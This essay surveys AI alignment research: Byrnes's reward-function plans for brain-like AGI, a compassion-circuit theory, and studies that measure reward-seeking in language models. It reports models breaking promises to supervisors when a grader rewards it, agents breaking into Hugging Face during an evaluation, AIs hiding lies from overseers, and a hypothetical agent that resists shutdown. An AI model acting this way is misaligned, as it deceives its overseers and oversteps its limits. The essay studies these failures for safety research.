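In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals with "callous indifference" to whether people, including its own programmers, live or die. He thinks much of language models' decent behaviour comes from imitation. A brain-like learner would instead do things because it had learned to expect reward from them, so any kindness would have to come from the reward function, the rule that calculates the reward.

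Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, says his main worry has not changed since he started writing about the subject in 2019. He imagines researchers who have almost worked out the brain's learning algorithm and still need to choose a reward function for it. At first they can use trial and error, switching the AI off and changing the reward whenever it misbehaves. At some point the AI becomes capable enough that a failed trial would be a catastrophe. Byrnes wants those researchers to have a literature of workable reward functions to draw on when they need one.

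Obvious reward functions can fail in more than one way. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post about how reinforcement learning shapes AI systems, imagines a powerful agent meant to make its user healthier with helpful exercise routines and some encouragement. Its reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent might seize control of its reward signal and set it to infinity, which researchers call wireheading. It might instead force the user to exercise forever and stop anyone from switching it off. The second failure is specification gaming, in which an agent pursues what the reward function measures rather than what the designer intended.

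Byrnes thinks part of the problem is that designers usually base rewards on outward behaviour alone. If an AI loses reward only when a supervisor catches it lying, training encourages it to hide its lies as well as to be honest. People often feel guilty about lies that nobody discovers, and Byrnes attributes this to rewards that depend partly on what a person is thinking. A similar reward for AI would need a reliable way to read its thoughts. Otherwise, the AI could learn to think about lying in a form that went undetected.

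He has two broad plans for giving a brain-like AGI good motives. In the first, developers let the AI learn about the world, find the internal pattern that represents something like human flourishing, and directly set its critic to value that pattern highly. In the second, they reverse-engineer human social instincts and build something similar into the reward function. At least a few people with these instincts turn out wise and kind, which is partial evidence that the second plan can work.

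In 2025 Byrnes concluded that these plans are two points on a spectrum. At one end, rewards keep reshaping what the AI wants throughout its life, so its desires move steadily closer to the reward function, including any mistakes in it. At the other end, developers stop the reshaping early, and the AI must rely on the desires it has by then in situations nobody foresaw.

Byrnes thinks both plans have severe problems that may be insoluble, but he has no better ideas. The first plan clashes with continual learning, since an AI might revise its concept of human flourishing after years of further thought. It would also create a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. At the end of 2025, Byrnes wrote that he had found applying neuroscience to alignment much harder than the neuroscience itself, partly because nobody can run experiments on an AI that doesn't exist. For 2026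 he planned to work towards either pseudocode for reward functions and training environments or a proof that no solution exists.

### A proposed circuit for compassion

The most developed part of the second plan is Byrnes's theory of a "compassion / spite circuit". It has to explain how a person can feel bad about a friend's broken arm when innate circuits contain no concept of friends or arms. In outline, he proposes this sequence:

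1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and other signs that a person is nearby.
2. A Thought Assessor learns to predict these detectors, so it also responds when someone merely thinks about a person.
3. Other assessors have learned from experience to predict pain. The concept of a broken arm is partly the same whoever's arm it is, so thinking about the friend's injury activates them too.
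4. The steering subsystem receives a prediction of pain along with a signal that the thought is about somebody else. It treats the pain as the other person's and produces a reward or penalty that depends on whether that person is a friend or an enemy.

A toy version of the last step could be:

reward = attitude to the person × the person's predicted feeling

If the injury counts as −0.8 and the thinker's attitude toward a close friend is 1, the reward for thinking about the friend's injury is −0.8, which motivates the thinker to help. If the attitude is 0.1, as for a stranger, the reward is only −0.08. If it is −1, as for an enemy, the reward is 0.8, so the thought is pleasant. In 2025 Byrnes divided the circuit's rewards into four kinds. He uses one of them, which responds to what others feel about the thinker, to explain why people enjoy approval and follow social norms.

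An engineer who copied the circuit would presumably want to leave out the spite. The compassion also has a flaw, because an agent can do what people often do and avoid the penalty by not thinking about those who are suffering.

Byrnes's biggest concern is that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody is far stronger than everyone else. Dictators are some evidence for this, since they presumably have ordinary social instincts too. These conditions would have to last as long as the agent kept running, and he doubts that developers could provide them. Researchers could test a crude version of the circuit in small simulated agents now, but they would learn little about how it works in an agent much more powerful than the people around it.

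### The case for concentrating on language models

*Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2016 essay of the same name, an early case for studying AI built with known methods. Christiano thought developers could conceivably build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He did not think anyone would know how to align it, or that building it would necessarily teach them how. He concluded that this scenario was a natural priority, and he rejected the excuse that nobody can do useful work without knowing what powerful AI will look like.

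His argument has become stronger in one respect, because the most capable AI systems of 2026 descend from methods that researchers had in 2016 or soon after. Researchers can also test their ideas on these systems. Someone who proposes a way to make a language model more honest can try it this month and find out whether it works, but Byrnes can't do the same for most of his proposals.

Language models may also do a lot of later alignment research, including research on brain-like AI. They already seem to be speeding up AI research. A model could work through candidate reward functions far faster than the few people now doing so, but it could also sabotage the work if it is untrustworthy. Aligning language models is therefore useful even if other architectures eventually replace them.

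They also pose risks now. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, cites this as a case where pursuing a high score led models to do things that nobody had rewarded in training. Meinke works at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their overseers.

Testing current models has limits even for researchers who expect language models to remain the dominant architecture. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that evaluations had become the organisation's second priority because they can't show what the next generation of models will do. Apollo's first priority is now to learn how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks, shape the behaviour of later systems.

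### Why Byrnes wants to prepare for both

Byrnes's most diplomatic reply is that nobody has built AGI by his definition, so nobody knows what kind of algorithm it will use. He concludes that different researchers should prepare for different possibilities, and he thinks brain-like AI is by far the more neglected one. He says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he doesn't want to discourage people from preparing for language models that reach superintelligence. This reply only requires people to consider his forecast plausible.

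Byrnes uses the same reasoning as Christiano's essay, which started from what was conceivable. But Christiano wanted people to study existing methods, while Byrnes has to reason about an algorithm that nobody has found, so he is more likely to solve the wrong problem.

Byrnes argues that researchers wouldn't have time to experiment on the algorithm after somebody finds it, because he expects very little work to separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. That expectation is the weakest of his numerical forecasts. If early versions improved over several years instead, researchers could do much of the alignment work on them, and preparing now would be less urgent.

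If language models discover the new algorithm first, Byrnes is content to leave the safety of those models to the many people already working on it. That is a reasonable way for researchers to divide the work, but a less convincing way to set priorities for the field, because models that discovered the algorithm would also influence how safely anyone used it.

### Reward-seeking in language models

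Since 2025, some research on language models has moved much closer to Byrnes's concerns. This work is about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a program that checks code.

Meinke distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. An AI in a boat-racing game once hacked its reward by learning to go round in circles collecting points, though it had no concept of a reward. A language model, by contrast, might notice that it could cheat on a coding test, decide that the grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem properly. This model is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and its good behaviour may end when it thinks nobody is checking.

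The difference is hard to measure, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically as long as both want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They wrote large sets of fictional articles and textbooks saying that the grader rewards one behaviour while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and calculated:

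grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

Using two copies matters because a document about some behaviour can make a model do it more often for other reasons, for instance by bringing it to mind. The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may take such a statement as a test and give the answer it thinks the tester wants.

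*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied its method to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

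The late version had broken its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the false documents didn't teach it to lie. They showed that it would keep its promise if it thought the grader wanted that.

A similar but weaker trend appeared across 14 coding tests that used harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to write. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps changed comparatively little. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please one authority. On a simple programming test, it identified the right authority each time. In another model, training in reward hacking raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points.

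This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it may not always do so. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence about o3, but it suggests that the amount or kind of reinforcement learning matters.

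### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation in a toy model similar to the equations biologists use for natural selection. Leaving out several details, the basic idea is:

change in share = speed × share × (1 − share) × (success with reward-seeking − success without it)

Suppose the model reasons about reward in 10% of attempts, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with such reasoning and 40% without it. If the speed is 1, the share of attempts with such reasoning rises by 1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, to 11.8%. The share keeps rising as long as the reasoning helps, but it starts to fall if the model learns to do the tasks better without it.

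The variety of training tasks affects whether a model learns task-specific tricks or learns to work out what a grader wants. A model that makes 100,000 attempts at one task can become very good at that task's tricks, but if it spreads those attempts evenly over 1,000 tasks, it gets only 100 at each. Working out what a grader wants may be useful on all 1,000 tasks, so the model could still practice that skill on every attempt. The toy model assumes that this skill carries over between tasks at least as well as the tricks do, which is plausible but needs testing.

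Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since developed a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they test it on real language models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If this is correct, the broad training that makes AI more general will also tend to make it more reward-seeking.

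### What carries over between the two kinds of AI

A theory of which habits reward encourages could be useful for any agent that learns from rewards. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI will have somewhat more in common with the systems that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with the language models of the 2020s. Researchers who work on reward-seeking now study language models partly as agents of that older kind, so alignment research on brain-like AGI and on language models increasingly faces the same problem.

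But the details may not transfer. Developers usually reward a language model for a whole attempt, while the critic in Byrnes's theory evaluates thoughts one after another throughout life. Højmark and colleagues' method also depends on text, because they changed a model's beliefs by training it on documents. Researchers would need another way to create two copies of a brain-like learner that differed only in what they believed about the grader, but comparing such copies would still be useful.

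Byrnes also worries about more than reward-seeking. The health agent that forces its user to exercise might never think about its reward. It might simply value heart rate, sleep and steps because its designers rewarded them. This agent would pass a test for reward-seeking, and only a better reward function would fix it. Language-model research is therefore probably more useful to Byrnes for detecting bad motives than for designing good ones.

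His research could also help alignment work on language models. If he found a reward that depended on an AI's thoughts without teaching the AI to hide them, developers could try it on these models immediately.

### How to divide the effort

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this overlap. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose there is a 70% chance that transformative AI will be a language model and a 30% chance that it will be brain-like, and 1,000 alignment researchers have to divide themselves between the two. The stakes are equal. Returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the number of people preparing for a scenario adds the same benefit if that scenario happens. With L researchers on language models and B on brain-like AI:

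expected benefit = 0.7 × log(L) + 0.3 × log(B)

One more researcher adds about 0.7/L to the total on language models, or 0.3/B on brain-like AI. The best division makes these equal, since otherwise moving somebody would help:

0.7/L = 0.3/B, so L = 700 and B = 300

Each scenario's best share of effort is therefore the same as its probability.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He is guessing what people believe and has not counted their working hours. But if 950 of 1,000 researchers worked on language models and 50 on brain-like AI, and the probabilities of the two paths were 0.7 and 0.3, one more person would add 0.7/950, or about 0.0007, by working on language models and 0.3/50, or 0.006, by working on brain-like AI. The next researcher would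 therefore do about eight times as much good by preparing for brain-like AI. The 950 to 50 split would be right only if brain-like AI had a 5% chance.

Transferable work changes this a lot. Suppose each language-model researcher also does a fifth as much for the brain-like scenario as a specialist would. The effective effort on brain-like AI is then B + 0.2L, and the best division becomes:

L = 0.7 × 1,000 / (1 − 0.2) = 875

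That leaves 125 specialists in brain-like AI instead of 300. If the transfer were about 26%, the best division would be 950 to 50, which matches Byrnes's estimate, and at 30% there would be no reason to have specialists. But if brain-like specialists also did a fifth as much for language models, the best number of them would go back up to 200.

If one scenario is more dangerous than the other, it deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be more dangerous, so he would multiply its 0.3 probability by some factor, such as three.

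| Assumptions | Best share for brain-like AI |
|---|---|
| Equal stakes, no transfer | 30% |
| A fifth of language-model work transfers | 12.5% |
| Brain-like AI has three times the stakes | 56% |
| Both | 45% |

Discounting work that nobody can test has the opposite effect. If research on an undiscovered algorithm is a third as effective as research on existing models, the discount exactly cancels the tripled stakes.

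The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Without transfer, that assumption makes it infinitely bad to ignore a scenario completely, so some hedging is always optimal. It also makes the first few researchers in a field extremely valuable, though in practice they might achieve little without colleagues or experiments. Still, the calculation shows that two people who agree on the chance of brain-like AI can reasonably disagree about priorities, because the amount of language-model work that transfers matters about as much as the forecast. Alignment researchers could learn more about how much transfers by trying their methods on agents that have never seen human text.

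### The hazard of studying the cortex

Safety research into how the cortex learns could help somebody build the AI that Byrnes fears. He "desperately" hopes that the people trying to find the cortex's algorithm will keep failing, at least until there is a much better safety plan. He thinks progress towards AGI depends mainly on researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find, so one published idea could do a lot of harm.

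He worries more because he expects training to be cheap. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups or people worldwide could train a superintelligence once the algorithm was known, so governments would gain little by monitoring the largest data centres. If brain-like AI did need a large data centre, regulators would have a much better chance of controlling it. He also complains that researchers who want to replace language models often use words like "robustness" and "interpretability" to present their work as safer. Campaigns that criticise only language models may help these researchers.

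One response is to study the steering subsystem, which contains the innate drives, before the learning algorithm. If researchers understood the learner first, developers could build a powerful AI before anybody knew what to reward it for. Understanding the drives first is fairly safe because it isn't enough to build a powerful learner. Byrnes's work on social instincts follows this order.

But some knowledge of drives could improve AI's capabilities too. Marblestone thinks training signals are what AI researchers can still learn from the brain. If he is right, engineers could use a better curiosity drive in the systems they already have. A circuit for compassion seems much less useful for improving capabilities, so safety researchers could concentrate on social drives and be more careful about publishing work on the rest. A large brain-mapping project couldn't separate social drives from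 the others as easily, because the same map would contain both.

Safety researchers also achieve little by holding back if others continue. Flourish alone has far more money for its search than anyone is likely to spend on Byrnes's questions. This is a reason for safety researchers not to add to the risk, but it also makes work on social drives more urgent.

### Other neuroscience-based safety proposals

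*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, surveys a wider range of ideas. It starts from the observation that people are the only known agents with general intelligence. People usually cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore without fatal accidents, understand what others mean and can cooperate. The paper's proposals include copying the brain's representations and architecture, building robust senses and movement from data about brains and bodies, fine-tuning AI on brain recordings, using neuroscience methods to interpret AI, and scaling up designs based on theories of cognition.

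Later results have weakened the case for the proposals that rely on similarity to brain activity, because high similarity scores turned out to be weak evidence that a model works like a brain. Training a model to score higher could therefore leave its motives unchanged. Stanford's new project to model human brain activity will provide much more data but face the same problem, unless the recordings show what people value as well as what they perceive.

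Interpretability looks more promising. OpenAI's researchers found an internal pattern linked to bad behaviour and then strengthened or weakened it, much as neuroscientists stimulate a group of neurons and watch how the animal responds. AI researchers can also record every unit in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, which neuroscientists can't do with a living brain. Methods like these would be useful for almost any architecture, as long as researchers can work out what the patterns mean.
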